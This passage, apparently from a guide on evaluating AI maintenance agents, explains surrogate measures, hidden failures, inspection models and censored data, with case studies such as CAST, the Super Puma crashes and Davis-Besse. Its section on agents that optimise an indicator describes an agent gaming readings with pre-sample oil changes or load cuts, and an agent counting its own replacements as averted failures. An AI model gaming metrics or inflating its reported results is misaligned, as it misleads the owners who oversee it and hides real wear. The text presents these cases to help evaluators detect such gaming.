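An ordinary confidence interval doesn't include this error. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports that a workshop of 26 specialists in online experiments found that intervals from a surrogate index are often much narrower than those from the long-term outcome. With pumps, this happens because the index replaces one or two actual failures with 200 predicted probabilities, which vary much less. Most of the apparent precision comes from the assumptions, even though an owner who would have needed 22 years of failures may seem to get an answer in one year.

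### The surrogate paradox

Heart attack survivors who have frequent extra heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppress the extra beats. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* recounts that such treatment was approved based on its effect on heart rhythm. According to the *Preliminary report* (1989) of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), it was unknown whether the treatment also prevented deaths, and the trial was meant to find out.

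CAST enrolled patients whose extra heartbeats the drugs could suppress and randomly assigned them to a drug or a placebo. Journal Watch reported that after an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the two drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo. Arrhythmia, which the drugs were supposed to prevent, killed 43 patients on the drugs and 16 on placebo. The investigators stopped giving the drugs. Non-fatal events such as fainting were about equally common in both groups, so a doctor watching for milder signs of trouble would have had no warning.

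In *Criteria for surrogate end points*, Chen, Geng and Jia (2007) used the name "surrogate paradox" for cases where a treatment improves the surrogate, and a better surrogate is associated with a better outcome, yet the treatment makes the outcome worse. They showed that this can happen even when the surrogate meets the previously proposed formal criteria.

*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) gives three conditions that together rule the paradox out. For pumps and vibration they are:

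- More vibration always means a higher chance of failure.
- Whatever limit one picks, no more pumps exceed it under the agent than under the crew.
- Among pumps with the same vibration, the agent's are no more likely to fail.

The condition about limits is easy to overlook because people usually compare averages. Suppose all 200 pumps vibrate at 4 mm/s when the crew maintains them, and the agent lowers 190 of them to 3 mm/s but lets the other ten rise to 12. The average improves to 3.45 mm/s. But if the chance of failure in the next year is 1% at 3 mm/s, 2% at 4 and 60% at 12, the expected number of failures rises from 4 to 7.9. A surrogate index that accounted for the steep rise in risk at high readings would show this increase, but a linear one might not.

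*Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* cites three questions from the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele for judging a surrogate before the outcomes are known. One is whether the treatment might cause harm by a route that bypasses the surrogate. For example, an agent that orders extra grease may quieten a worn bearing, while the excess forces out the seal. Another is whether the treatment might improve the surrogate in individuals other than those for whom the surrogate matters. For example, an agent might realign the couplings of pumps that nearly always fail from corrosion.

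VanderWeele's other question is whether something else causes both the surrogate and the outcome. Sand in the water, for instance, makes a pump vibrate and wears it out. Suppose an agent rebalances every pump's impeller, which lowers vibration by 1 mm/s but does nothing about the sand. A pump that reads 3 mm/s under the agent would have read 4 mm/s under the crew, so it is handling sandier water than the crew's pumps that read 3 mm/s, and it will fail sooner. Predictions based on the old records would be the same for both pumps. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) points out that such a hidden common cause can break Prentice's criterion even when the treatment affects the outcome only through the surrogates, and that the index then overestimates the benefit.

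A surrogate that fails in one setting may still work in others. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* (2026) argues that doctors applied CAST's result to patients with quite different heart conditions, for whom they had no direct evidence.

### Agents that optimise an indicator

In old records, a reading predicts failure partly because nobody was trying to change the reading for its own sake. If a vendor has trained an agent to keep readings low, they may no longer predict failure.

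Iron particles build up in a gearbox's oil until somebody changes the oil. If an agent orders an oil change in the week before each sample, the iron count drops but the gears wear as fast as before. The agent can do this without intending to deceive anyone. An oil change might cost $200 and a new set of gears $5,000, so an agent searching for the cheapest way to a low count will choose the oil change. A process agent could similarly lower vibration readings by reducing the load whenever a survey is due.

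Athey and colleagues describe the same problem in advertising. If past advertisements were informative, many of the people who clicked on them went on to buy, so clicks look like a good surrogate for sales. But a clickbait advertisement gets clicks without producing sales. A participant in a workshop described by Sigerson and colleagues gave another example. A platform might notice that people who are active after seven days tend to be active after 60, and start sending everyone a notification every seven days.

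Training on an early result can also fail to help. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compares policies meant to raise revenue over 18 months. One was trained on a surrogate index, and others were trained directly on revenue from the first one to six months. The policies trained on early revenue did not detectably beat existing practice.

Using several readings makes gaming harder, because an action that fakes one may not affect the others. Athey and colleagues suggest measuring time spent on the website as well as clicks. For the gearbox, the owner could divide the iron count by the running hours since the last oil change, and also check vibration. It also helps to keep one measurement out of the agent's objective, such as an inspection by a technician on dates the agent can't predict. If the readings the agent optimises improve but the inspection results don't, something is probably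 wrong. The inspections stop being an independent check if the vendor retrains the agent on their results.

### Effects among early responders

Some repairs give an early sign of whether they worked. For example, a pump's vibration may fall within days of an overhaul. An owner might want to know how much an overhaul reduces later failures in pumps whose vibration falls, and whether to try something else on the rest.

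Comparing responders with pumps that had no overhaul would be misleading, because the responders may have been in better condition to begin with. The fair comparison is with those untreated pumps that would have responded to an overhaul, and nobody can tell which they are. Nordland gets around this with an exclusion assumption: on average, the treatment has no effect on non-responders. In a randomised trial the whole effect must then come from the responders, so

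effect among responders = effect in the whole group / share of treated units that respond

Suppose overhauls reduce the five-year failure probability from 20% to 12%, and 80% of overhauled pumps respond. The average reduction among pumps that respond is then 8/0.8, or 10 percentage points.

That figure is correct only if the exclusion assumption holds. A pump may still vibrate after an overhaul because the crew reassembled it badly. If overhauls raise the failure probability of non-responders by 10 points, the true benefit among responders is 12.5 points, and the formula does not show the harm to non-responders. An overhaul may also include a new seal, which prevents leaks without affecting vibration. If that lowers the failure probability of non-responders by 4 points, the benefit among responders is only 9 points.

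Nordland applied the method to LEADER, a trial of the diabetes drug liraglutide in 9,340 patients. Non-responders were patients whose long-term blood sugar was high at the start and had not fallen by a set amount after about three months. The drug raised the share of patients who had avoided death, heart attack and stroke at 50 months by 2.1 percentage points overall. The increase was about 2.3 points among responders, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.4 to 4.1. The two estimates are close because most patients counted as responders under this definition.

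The method also handles censoring that depends on the early response, which is likely in maintenance. An owner may replace a pump early because it still vibrates, so nobody learns when it would have failed. According to Nordland, an earlier estimator in *Estimating the treatment effect in a subgroup* (2018) required censoring to be unrelated to the early response, while Nordland's version allows them to be related. In a simulation where the true effect was about 17 percentage points, ignoring the early response gave an estimate of 19.

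None of this shortens the wait for a first answer, because the formula needs the long-term results of the whole trial. The estimate is useful afterwards, for designing a policy that changes course when the early sign is missing. Because no data can confirm the exclusion assumption, Nordland warns against ever using the estimate as the primary outcome of a medical study. The same caution seems right when a vendor reports an agent's results only for machines that responded.

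### Learning from earlier trials

Most recent work on predicting long-term effects comes from online platforms, which run thousands of short experiments a year. The specialists at the workshop mostly thought that effects rarely change sign over time. Sigerson and colleagues cite an analysis of 200 Netflix experiments in which the decision after two weeks agreed with the decision after two months in 95% of cases. The specialists also found it hard to improve on the simplest surrogate, the early value of the outcome itself.

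Neither finding should reassure the owner of the pumps much. Deferring maintenance saves money at first and costs money later, so we should expect its effect to change sign, as it does in year four of the table at the start of this section. The workshop's exceptions include the closest online parallels. Games that extract more money from their players gain revenue at first and lose it when the players leave. When Facebook removed some of its quality filters for a random group of users, those users were more active after a month and less active after two years. Pump failures are also very infrequent, and the workshop listed infrequent events among the cases where the early value of an outcome can be a poor guide.

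Hartog, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Many Hands Make Light Work*, predict an experiment's long-term effects using data from completed experiments. Their method selects the past experiments whose early effects were most similar to those of the new one, and fits a line to them that predicts late effects from early ones. They tried it on data from 196 experiments at the delivery company DoorDash, using the first 20 days to predict the effect on day 55. For pumps, each past introduction of an agent would supply one data point, which might pair the change in vibration after three months with the change in failures after three years. The method doesn't require Prentice's criterion, because the long-term effects of past trials already include any harm that bypassed the readings.

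This matters because an agent keeps making decisions after the early readings. As Hartog and colleagues note, treatment that continues past the short-term window can violate Prentice's criterion. Vibration in month 12 can't reflect a service that the agent will cancel in month 13. An ordinary surrogate index, trained on pumps that crews maintained, in effect predicts what would happen if the agent ran the fleet for a year and then handed it back to the crews. The same gap separates the $1 million from the $7.2 million.

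The drawback is that each trial, however large, counts as a single observation. DoorDash has hundreds of trials, while a plant has perhaps one or two, and even a large vendor may have only a few dozen that ran for years. These long trials are also a biased sample because companies tend to stop trials that are going badly, which leaves little evidence of what the early results of harmful agents look like.

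Chance can also make vibration seem to predict the agent's effect on failures across many trials. If the agent happens to get the sturdier pumps in one trial, vibration and failures will both be lower in that trial, even if the agent did nothing. One remedy that Sigerson and colleagues list is to split each trial at random into two halves, then measure the early effect, on vibration, in one half and the late effect, on failures, in the other. Chance differences in the two halves are independent, so they no longer produce a false pattern.

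The workshop concluded that nothing can replace a well-run long-term experiment, and that even a few are valuable because they can show whether a surrogate works. For example, a vendor could have a fixed version of its agent manage some pumps at several plants for five years while the crew manages others. By then customers would be using a much later version, but the trial would still show whether the early readings predicted the failures. If they did, the vendor could use those readings to judge the new version, as long as it affects the pumps in the same ways as the old one.

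## Degradation that monitoring does not see

Surrogates are useful only if some reading changes as a machine wears. There are three common situations in which the routine readings stay normal:

- A standby device has failed, but nobody has needed it yet.
- The sensors don't respond to the kind of damage that is developing.
- A controller compensates for the damage, so the reading it controls stays on target.

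### Standby devices and failure on demand

A relief valve stays shut until the pressure in a tank gets too high. If it rusts shut, nothing in the daily records changes, and the owner finds out at the next test or when the pressure rises and the valve doesn't open. Engineers call this a hidden failure. The probability of failure on demand is the chance that such a device won't work when needed.

Suppose the device fails at a constant rate of λ per year, and a crew tests it every T years and repairs it if necessary. The probability that it has failed by time t after a test is 1 − e^(−λt), which is close to λt when λt is small. The average over the whole interval is

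(1/T) ∫₀ᵀ λt dt = λT/2

If a valve has 0.02 failures a year and crews test it annually, its average probability of failure on demand is 1%. If an agent extends the test interval to four years, the saving on tests is visible at once, but the added risk is not. The average probability rises to 4%, and the probability just before each test is nearly 8%.

Suppose the agent does this with 200 relief valves, and crews now test a quarter of them each year:

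| | Tests per year | Failed valves found per year | Failed valves in service at any time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly tests | 200 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| Four-yearly tests, after the changeover | 50 | 3.8 | 7.8 |

Crews find almost as many failed valves as before, although nearly four times as many are out of action. The records are even more misleading in the first year of the changeover, when crews test 50 valves that they last tested a year earlier and find one failure instead of the usual four. A manager could easily read this as a 75% improvement. The share of tests that find a failure is a better statistic, but it too stays at 2% in the first year and reaches 7.7% only in the fourth.

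If the plant has ten pressure surges a year, a valve tested every year will fail to open about once a decade, and a valve tested every four years will fail to open about once every two and a half years.

The time between tests matters more when equipment has a backup. If a tank has two relief valves that fail independently, and crews test both on the same day, the probability that neither works averages (λT)²/3, where λ is each valve's failure rate and T is the time between tests. Testing every four years instead of every year multiplies this probability by 16, from about one in 7,500 to one in 470. Testing the two valves half an interval apart would reduce the probability by three-eighths, but an agent that bundles jobs to save visits will tend to schedule both tests on the same day.

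Tests can also miss failures. A bench test may show that a valve opens without revealing that the pipe behind it is blocked. If the yearly test detects only 80% of failures, and the rest persist until an overhaul every ten years, the average probability of failure on demand is 2.8%, compared with 1% if the test detected every failure. Most of the 2.8% comes from failures that the test can't detect, so a perfect record of completed tests would be little evidence that the probability is low.

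### Inspections and the delay-time model

Most machines run continuously and, before they fail, show some sign of a defect that an inspection could find. The delay-time model describes how often inspections catch defects before they cause failures. The delay time, h, runs from when an inspector could first notice a defect to when it causes a failure.

Suppose crews inspect every T months, find every defect that is present, and repair it. A defect can arise at any moment between two inspections with equal probability. One with a delay time of h becomes a failure only if it arises more than h months before the next inspection, which has a probability of (T − h)/T. If f(h) is the probability density of delay times, the share of defects that become failures is

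∫₀ᵀ ((T − h)/T) f(h) dh

If delay times are spread evenly between 0 and 12 months, f(h) is 1/12, and for intervals of up to a year the share is simply T/24:

| Months between inspections | Share of defects that become failures |
|---|---|
| 3 | 12.5% |
| 6 | 25% |
| 12 | 50% |
| 24 | 75% |

(The last row needs a slightly different calculation, because no delay is longer than 12 months.)

Suppose a fleet develops 40 defects a year, and an agent replaces six-monthly inspections with yearly ones. The expected number of failures rises from 10 to 20 a year. A six-month trial would show no change, because no inspection is due before then under either schedule and the fleet has five failures either way. The increase comes in the next six months, when the fleet has 15 failures instead of five.

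The benefit of inspecting depends on how long defects take to cause failures. If every defect took exactly one month, 83% would cause failures with six-monthly inspections and 92% with yearly ones, so the agent would be right to cut most inspections. Yearly inspections would prevent all failures if every defect took 18 months. As with yearly overhauls, a plant that has always inspected every six months has little data on how longer intervals would affect failures.

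Inspectors also miss defects. If each six-monthly inspection finds only half of the defects present, 56% of defects become failures, slightly more than with perfect yearly inspections. An agent could therefore keep to the schedule and still do badly, for example by allotting too little time to each inspection.

### Damage that a controller hides

Suppose a cooler has to keep a machine's oil at 45 °C. A controller opens a water valve further when the oil gets warmer. When the cooler is clean, the valve is 40% open. Deposits then build up inside the tubes, and each month the valve has to open 5 percentage points further to remove the same heat. The oil stays at 45 °C for a year, until the valve is fully open and the temperature begins to rise.

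The controller will run out of cooling sooner, after eight months, if a hot day requires another 20 points of valve opening. An evaluator who rated a process agent on how well it held the temperature would have given it a perfect score until then.

In this case the degradation shows up in the valve position instead of the temperature. An evaluator should record the controller's actions as well as their results, and compare valve positions at the same load and water temperature, since both also affect how much cooling the oil needs. The evaluator can also hold the valve at a fixed opening for a few minutes and measure how far the temperature drifts. This disturbs the process a little, but it prevents the controller from compensating for the degradation during the test.

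A capable process agent may make such degradation harder to detect. A simple controller adjusts one valve, while an agent might also speed up a pump, shift load to another cooler and slow production slightly. Each change could be too small to notice. When the ENEOS operators adjusted their tower's valves by hand, they could notice that they were opening one further each month. Once an agent takes over, somebody has to look for such trends deliberately.

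Hard disks also compensate for damage. When a drive marks part of its surface as bad, it moves the data to a spare area, and the computer keeps working normally. But the drive counts these moves, so operators can monitor the compensation directly.

### Disk drives that fail without warning

Disk drives are an unusually good source of evidence about monitoring because large operators have thousands of failures to study. Most drives keep a set of counters called SMART, including read errors, relocated data and temperature.

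*Failure Trends in a Large Disk Drive Population* (Pinheiro, Weber and Barroso, 2007) covers more than 100,000 drives at Google, with nine months of SMART readings. Four of the SMART counters were strongly associated with failure. After a drive's first scan error (a fault it finds while checking its own surface), it was 39 times more likely to fail within 60 days than a drive without one. After its first relocation of data, it was 14 times more likely.

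Yet over 56% of the drives that failed had a count of zero on all four strong signals, and over 36% had a count of zero on every SMART counter, excluding temperature. An agent that replaced drives based on the four strong signals could therefore have anticipated at most 44% of failures. Pinheiro and colleagues concluded that SMART data alone were unlikely to predict the failure of individual drives, and suggested adding other signals, such as unusual changes in performance.

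Newer data look better at first. In *Drive Failure and Lifetime Simulation in the Backblaze Drive Statistics Corpus, 2013–2026*, Amer and Long (2026) analysed 504,656 drives at the storage company Backblaze, of which 31,899 had failed. They counted a drive as showing a warning once any of five SMART counters had risen above zero. Only 23.8% of the failures came without a warning, and 58% of the failed drives had shown one for more than 30 days. Backblaze's *What SMART Stats Tell Us About Hard Drives* had reported almost the same share of failures without a warning, 23.3%, in 2016.

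The two studies used different drives and signals, and they also defined failure differently. Google's technicians didn't use the SMART counters to decide which drives to replace, but Backblaze does, as its *Hard Drive SMART Stats* explains. When a drive's counter of uncorrectable errors rises above zero, Backblaze schedules the drive for replacement and counts it as failed once removed. Some of the association between warnings and failures in Backblaze's data therefore results from its replacement policy.

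This can inflate the figures a lot. Suppose 100 drives are about to stop working and 44 of them show a warning. If the operator also replaces 80 warned drives that would have kept running, and records them as failures, then 124 of the 180 recorded failures, or 69%, had a warning, even though the monitoring still detected only 44% of the real ones. A maintenance agent that replaces parts in response to its own alarms and logs each replacement as a failure averted would inflate its results in the same way.

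Pinheiro and colleagues cite reports in which manufacturers found no defect in 15 to 60% of the drives that users had returned as failed.

The amount of warning also depends on when the operator has to decide. From 2014 to 2026, 76% of Backblaze's failed drives had a warning by the day they failed, but only 39% had one at the start of that calendar year. An agent that orders spare drives once a year would have to plan for the other 61% without knowing which drives they were.

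Amer and Long found a warning before 80% of failures in Seagate drives, but before only 41% in Western Digital drives. Two of the five counters are above zero almost exclusively on Seagate drives. This method treats a drive that doesn't report a counter like one whose counter reads zero, so a fleet can look healthier simply because its equipment measures less.

Machine learning has helped only a little. Amer and Long measured how well various methods ranked drives by risk, using the AUC, a score that is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. For failures within a year, a drive's model and age scored 0.64, and adding the simple warning raised this to 0.73. Machine learning on the full monthly SMART records scored 0.74. Over 90 days it scored 0.83, but it predicted 22% too many failures.

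### Two helicopter gearboxes

On 1 April 2009 the main rotor of a Super Puma helicopter, registration G-REDL, broke away over the North Sea, killing all 16 people on board. A fatigue crack had broken one of the eight planet gears (gears that circle a central one) in the last stage of the main gearbox. During certification, the manufacturer had persuaded the regulator that the probability of such a failure was below one in a billion.

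One system on the helicopter analysed gearbox vibration, and magnetic detectors collected metal chips from the oil. *Report on the accident to Aerospatiale (Eurocopter) AS332 L2 Super Puma* (Jarvis and Sleight, 2011), the official British investigation, found no unusual trend in the vibration data up to the last reading before the accident.

Vibration sensors worked well on some other parts, such as the bearings of the tail rotor's drive shaft, because engineers could mount them close by. The planet gears' bearings move inside the gearbox, and their faint, high-frequency vibration fades before it reaches a sensor. A later review of all known cases on this type of helicopter found no change in vibration in any case where the bearing surface of a planet gear had begun to flake.

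The manufacturer relied on metal particles to reveal this damage. On 25 March, 36 flying hours before the accident, engineers found a single particle on a detector. The manual gave them written descriptions and basic chemical tests for identifying it, and they took it for silver or cadmium plating, which required no further action, but it had come from the gear that later broke. They also consulted the manufacturer, whose staff believed that several particles had come from a different part of the gearbox. Nobody opened the part with the planet gears. The operator checked the detectors repeatedly over the next 31 flying hours and found nothing more.

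A ring of magnets, fitted to keep debris out of the rest of the gearbox, had made chips less likely to reach a detector. After the accident, the European regulator ordered operators to remove the magnets and inspect the detectors more often. Jarvis and Sleight also recommended adding another method, such as testing the oil for microscopic debris. After a similar crash in Brunei in 1980, investigators had reanalysed old oil samples and found that they could have given timely warning, but the manufacturer stopped supporting such tests in 1986, arguing that it was always safe to wait for the conventional warnings.

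These measures did not prevent a second accident. On 29 April 2016 a newer Super Puma, registration LN-OJF, lost its rotor near Bergen, Norway, when the same kind of gear broke, and all 13 people on board died. According to Flight Safety Australia's *Planet gears implicated in Norway helicopter crash*, the vibration monitoring was working properly and had found no anomalies. The chip detectors gave no warning either.

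*Airbus Helicopters EC 225 LP Super Puma*, an account by the US Federal Aviation Administration, explains why. The crack had started at a tiny pit in the bearing surface and grown mostly below the surface, shedding little metal. Tests after the first accident showed that the detector nearest the planet gears caught only about 12% of the debris, while about 44% got stuck in the oil cooler. The designers had assumed that a bearing surface would flake well before a gear could break, and that the detectors would catch the flakes in time.

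The delay-time model suggests that scheduled inspections would have caught few cracks like those in LN-OJF's gear. Those cracks developed within at most 260 flying hours, and the gears had an operating limit of 4,400 hours. If crews had looked inside gearboxes only at that limit, and such cracks could start at any time, at least 94% of them would have led to failure before the inspection.

The time from a visible sign of damage to failure is also hard to predict. G-REDL lasted only 36 hours after its particle was found. In March 2011, engineers found several small particles in the gearbox of another Super Puma, G-REDN. They monitored it closely for 25 flying hours, found nothing more, and ended the close monitoring. Further particles appeared 87 hours after the first, and when engineers opened the gearbox, they found a planet gear that had flaked in five places but was still whole.

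There was other evidence, but nobody had collected it systematically. The gears had bearings from two suppliers. None of the gears with one supplier's bearings had reached the operating limit, and only 10% of those with the other's had. Crews had removed the rest early, usually because of damage. Jarvis and Sleight heard that some overhaul shops threw rejected gears away without sending them for investigation. The manufacturer had examined one flaked gear from 2005 in a laboratory and missed cracks that it found later. The FAA account concludes that the company had no suitable system for assessing trends in these removals.

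After the second accident, the US regulator grounded both models until 2021. To fly again, operators had to replace certain gears and install a new magnetic plug that collects particles before they reach the oil cooler. European rules now require manufacturers to demonstrate that their chip detectors work, which no manufacturer had to do before.

A maintenance agent with all of LN-OJF's monitoring data would have had no reason to ground the helicopter, and would have scored perfectly on any test of whether it responded to every alarm. To judge such an agent, an evaluator needs a list of the ways each critical part can fail, with evidence that each failure would show up in some reading early enough to act on. Without that evidence, the evaluator should give very little weight to the absence of alarms.

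### Corrosion at Davis-Besse

In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio were repairing a cracked nozzle on the lid of the reactor vessel when they found a cavity in the lid beside it. The lid is normally 165 mm of carbon steel, according to Nuclear Engineering International. In the cavity, only a stainless steel lining about 9.5 mm thick remained. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) explains that the lining was there to resist corrosion, not to provide strength. If the lining had broken, the reactor would have begun to lose its cooling water.

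The water in this type of reactor contains boric acid. It had leaked through cracks in the nozzle and corroded the steel. The industry had considered this possibility in 1993. NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation* reports that the industry thought serious corrosion was unlikely because someone would detect a leaking nozzle first, and that the regulator agreed.

In terms of the delay-time model, this was a claim that the delay between a detectable leak and serious damage was long compared with the time needed to find the leak. It also required inspectors to recognise a leak when they saw one. During a refuelling shutdown in 2000, the NRC's resident inspector was shown a picture of rust and boric acid on the lid, which is included in a report by the congressional auditor GAO. This visible evidence of a leak didn't lead anyone to the cavity, which was discovered two years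 later.

*Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*, a summary of the lessons learned, says that workers found the cavity by chance. It reports that a task force judged the damage preventable and blamed the NRC, the owner and the industry for failing to follow up on relevant experience. The task force made 51 recommendations to the NRC, and the agency's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force* says that senior managers endorsed all but two. The NRC also sent plant owners an order about inspecting their reactor vessel lids.

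### Inspecting healthy machines at random

At Davis-Besse, a repair happened to expose damage that nobody was looking for. An owner can check for such hidden damage regularly by having crews open a random sample of machines, including those for which monitoring shows no problem.

Opening only the machines that a monitoring system flags shows how often its alarms are right, but not how many worn machines it misses. Suppose the system flags ten of 200 pumps, and technicians find that eight of them are badly worn. They then open 38 of the other 190, chosen at random, and find two more badly worn pumps. This suggests that about ten of the 190 are badly worn, so the system has found only eight of about 18.

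Such estimates are rough. With two worn pumps among 38, the 95% confidence interval for the number among all 190 pumps is 2 to 31. The system may have caught anywhere from a fifth to four-fifths of the worn pumps. But the owner now knows that the system misses some, which the alarms alone could not have shown.

Finding no wear in a sample is also only moderately reassuring. If ten of 200 pumps are worn, technicians must open 51 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. At $2,000 per inspection, that costs $102,000. Opening a machine can also damage it, for example if a seal is badly fitted afterward. If 1% of inspections lead to a failure costing $50,000, the expected damage adds $25,500. The total of $127,500 is well worth paying if ten hidden failures would cost $500,000, but not if there is probably only one.

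Opening more gearboxes would create more chances for debris to enter and cause damage. Jarvis and Sleight could not rule out that foreign debris had started the crack in G-REDL's gear. They considered whether the debris had got in 150 flying hours before the accident, when engineers replaced part of the housing, although the operator had taken all reasonable precautions.

The cheapest way to get more from each inspection is to examine parts that crews have already removed, which the helicopter manufacturer failed to do consistently. Jarvis and Sleight describe a trial of new vibration software in which the researchers couldn't obtain a single report on the condition of the gearboxes that operators had rejected. Without those reports, they often couldn't tell what the vibration trends meant. Rejected parts can show whether an alarm was right, but the owner must also examine some apparently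 healthy parts to find out what the alarms miss.

It also helps to inspect a larger share of the machines whose maintenance the agent has changed most, such as the pumps whose service it has postponed longest. Every machine should still have some chance of being selected, and the analyst has to correct for the unequal chances. If technicians open 20 of the 50 most neglected pumps and 15 of the other 150, each worn pump they find counts as 2.5 worn pumps in the first group and 10 in the second.

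Measuring how worn each part is, instead of recording whether it passes, brings the largest gain. Suppose the owner wants to compare pumps under the agent with pumps under the crew, at a 5% false alarm rate and 80% power. If 15% of the agent's pumps are badly worn, compared with 5% of the crew's, technicians need to open about 110 in each group. But if they measure the depth of wear, and the agent's pumps are on average one standard deviation more worn than the crew's, about 13 in each group are enough. Measuring that many would cost around $50,000 and take weeks, while a comparison based on failures could take decades.

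## How maintenance hides failures from the data

Opening machines costs money, so most owners will start with the records they already have. Maintenance crews' work left gaps in those records, and collecting more records of the same kind doesn't fill them.

The best-known story about such a gap comes from the Second World War. According to *Selection bias and bombers* (Cook, 2008), the British asked the statistician Abraham Wald where to add armour to bombers. Wald recommended the places where returning planes had no damage, because planes hit there had not come back. Casselman, in *The Legend of Abraham Wald*, warns that there is "very little evidence for the best bits" of the story. But the statistical work is real. *A Method of Estimating Plane Vulnerability Based on Damage of Survivors* (Wald, 1980) reprints the wartime memoranda, and analysts used Wald's method on data from the Korean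 and Vietnam wars.

Suppose 100 bombers take one hit each, 50 in an engine and 50 in the fuselage. The engine hits bring down 30 planes and the fuselage hits bring down five. The returning planes then have 20 holes in engines and 45 in fuselages, so armouring the part with more holes would protect the wrong one. An analyst who sees only these planes can't tell whether engines are fragile or gunners seldom hit them. According to Cook, Wald assumed that hits fell at random because nobody could aim accurately. Under that assumption, if engines and fuselages are equally large targets, at least 25 engine hits must be missing from the data.

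Maintenance records have a similar gap, because a better crew prevents more failures and leaves fewer to learn from. This gap is harder to measure. An air force knows how many planes failed to return, but a plant's owner doesn't know how many of the bearings replaced last year were about to seize, because nobody kept running them to find out.

Resnikoff described this dilemma in 1978, in a statement quoted in Reliabilityweb's *Maintenance management*. Planners think they most need information about critical failures, but acquiring it is "in principle unacceptable and is evidence of the failure of the maintenance program", because such failures can kill people. They therefore have to design a policy without data on the failures it is meant to prevent. In *Reliability-Centered Maintenance*, a 1978 report for the US Department of Defense, Nowlan and Heap explained that it takes many failures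 to plot a failure rate against age. The owner has to take preventive measures after the first serious failure, so the data never accumulate.

Reliabilityweb adds that trivial failures, by contrast, are common in the records because owners let them happen. An agent trained on these records may have thousands of examples of burnt-out lamps but none of fires.

### Averaging completed lifetimes

Records can mislead even when crews ignore a machine's condition. *Data Driven Block Replacement Scheduling* (Ganesaraman and Kulkarni, 2026) studies fleets in which crews replace each machine when it fails and also replace all the machines at regular intervals, whatever their condition. The scheduled replacements censor most lifetimes in such a fleet. Averaging only the completed lifetimes makes the machines seem short-lived, as it did for the 200 pumps in their first year, and may lead an owner to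 replace them too often.

The error can be large. In one simulated fleet, machines last between 1 and 11 periods, with a mean of 6, and the cheapest policy is to replace them all every three periods. Under that policy, only about 5.5% of new machines fail by the next scheduled replacement, after 2.8 periods on average. An analyst who averaged only the lifetimes that ended in failure would put the mean life at less than half its true value.

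The standard remedy is the Kaplan–Meier estimator, which dates from 1958. At each age tⱼ at which machines failed, the analyst counts the failures, dⱼ, and the machines that were still running and under observation just before, nⱼ. The estimated probability of surviving beyond age t is

Ŝ(t) = ∏ (1 − dⱼ/nⱼ), multiplied over all failure ages tⱼ up to t

Suppose two of ten pumps fail at age one. At age two, a crew withdraws four of the remaining eight that still work. At age three, one of the last four fails. The estimated probability of survival beyond age three is (1 − 2/10) × (1 − 1/4), or 60%. The calculation counts the withdrawn pumps as survivors until age two and excludes them after that.

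Ganesaraman and Kulkarni proved that a scheduling method based on this estimator eventually finds the cheapest interval. In a simulation, the method chose that interval for most of the first 50 replacement cycles. Records from a long interval also show what would have happened under any shorter one, but not under a longer one, because the Kaplan–Meier curve stops at the age when crews replace everything.

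The proof requires independent censoring, meaning that the crew's reason for withdrawing a machine is unrelated to how soon it would have failed. A fixed schedule meets this condition because the crew replaces good and bad machines on the same day.

### Crews that act on warnings

The calculation for the ten pumps assumes that the four withdrawn pumps would have done as well as the four that stayed, so one of the withdrawn pumps would have failed by age three. The records would be the same whatever the reason for the withdrawal, but the assumption may not hold for every reason. It is reasonable if the crew needed the floor space. If the crew withdrew the pumps because they had begun to rattle, perhaps all four would have failed, and the true chance of surviving beyond age three was 30%. If the crew moved its four best pumps to a more important job, perhaps none would have failed, and the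 chance was 70%.

Statisticians call censoring informative when a part's removal is related to when it would have failed. Condition-based maintenance produces such censoring by design. A crew that replaces bearings when vibration rises removes the ones closest to failure, and an analyst who treats them as ordinary survivors will overestimate how long bearings last.

Lindqvist and Langseth (2004), in *Statistical Modelling and Inference for Component Failure Times Under Preventive Maintenance*, describe the problem as one of competing risks. Let X be the time at which a component fails or would have failed, and Z the time at which a crew does or would have done preventive work on it. The records contain only

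Y = min(X, Z), and which of the two came first

To predict what happens under a different policy, an evaluator needs the distribution of X, which describes the component without preventive work:

F_X(t) = P(X ≤ t)

With enough records, the evaluator can estimate two other functions as precisely as desired:

F\*_X(t) = P(X ≤ t and X < Z), the share of components that have failed by age t
F\*_Z(t) = P(Z ≤ t and Z < X), the share that had preventive work by age t

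But many different distributions of X are consistent with the same F\*_X and F\*_Z. Even with infinitely many records, we could not identify the right one without an assumption about how X and Z are related.

Take a fleet with 100 bearings in service. Each year ten fail and crews replace 40 others that are still working. Neither rate depends on a bearing's age. A new agent proposes to stop the preventive replacements. What happens next depends on a fact that isn't in the records:

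| The 40 bearings replaced each year | Mean life without preventive work | Failures a year if preventive work stops |
|---|---|---|
| were no closer to failure than the rest | 10 years | 10 |
| were all just about to fail | 2 years | 50 |
| would have lasted forever | no limit | falls towards 0 |

If the replaced bearings were no worse than the others, the crew replaced them needlessly and the agent is right. If they were about to fail, the agent will cause five times as many failures. The last row is absurd for real bearings, but the records don't rule it out.

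The evaluator can still calculate limits. At least the components that failed by age t would have failed by then, and at most all those that either failed or had preventive work:

F\*_X(t) ≤ F_X(t) ≤ F\*_X(t) + F\*_Z(t)

Between 13% and 63% of the bearings would fail within two years of installation. *Analysis of Reliability Data Using Subsurvival Functions and Censoring Models* (2023) illustrates both approaches on data from a reporting system called ATV. It uses bounds, which need no assumption about X and Z, and maintenance models, which need one but give a definite failure rate. Its graphs also show that identical systems can leave different records under different maintenance policies. An evaluator who compared two plants by their failure records could therefore easily attribute to the machines a difference that came from the maintenance crews.

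Rejected parts can show whether an alarm was right, and they are often also the best evidence for choosing an assumption. For example, deep pitting on bearings suggests that they were close to failure.

### Random signs and the repair alert model

The most common assumption is that X and Z are independent. Lindqvist and Langseth reject it for maintenance, because crews usually know something about the condition of what they maintain. They instead use random signs censoring, which the statistician R. M. Cooke developed. In this model, a component gives some sign before it fails, and the crew notices the sign with a probability q that doesn't depend on the age at which the component would fail. In symbols, the event Z < X is independent of X.

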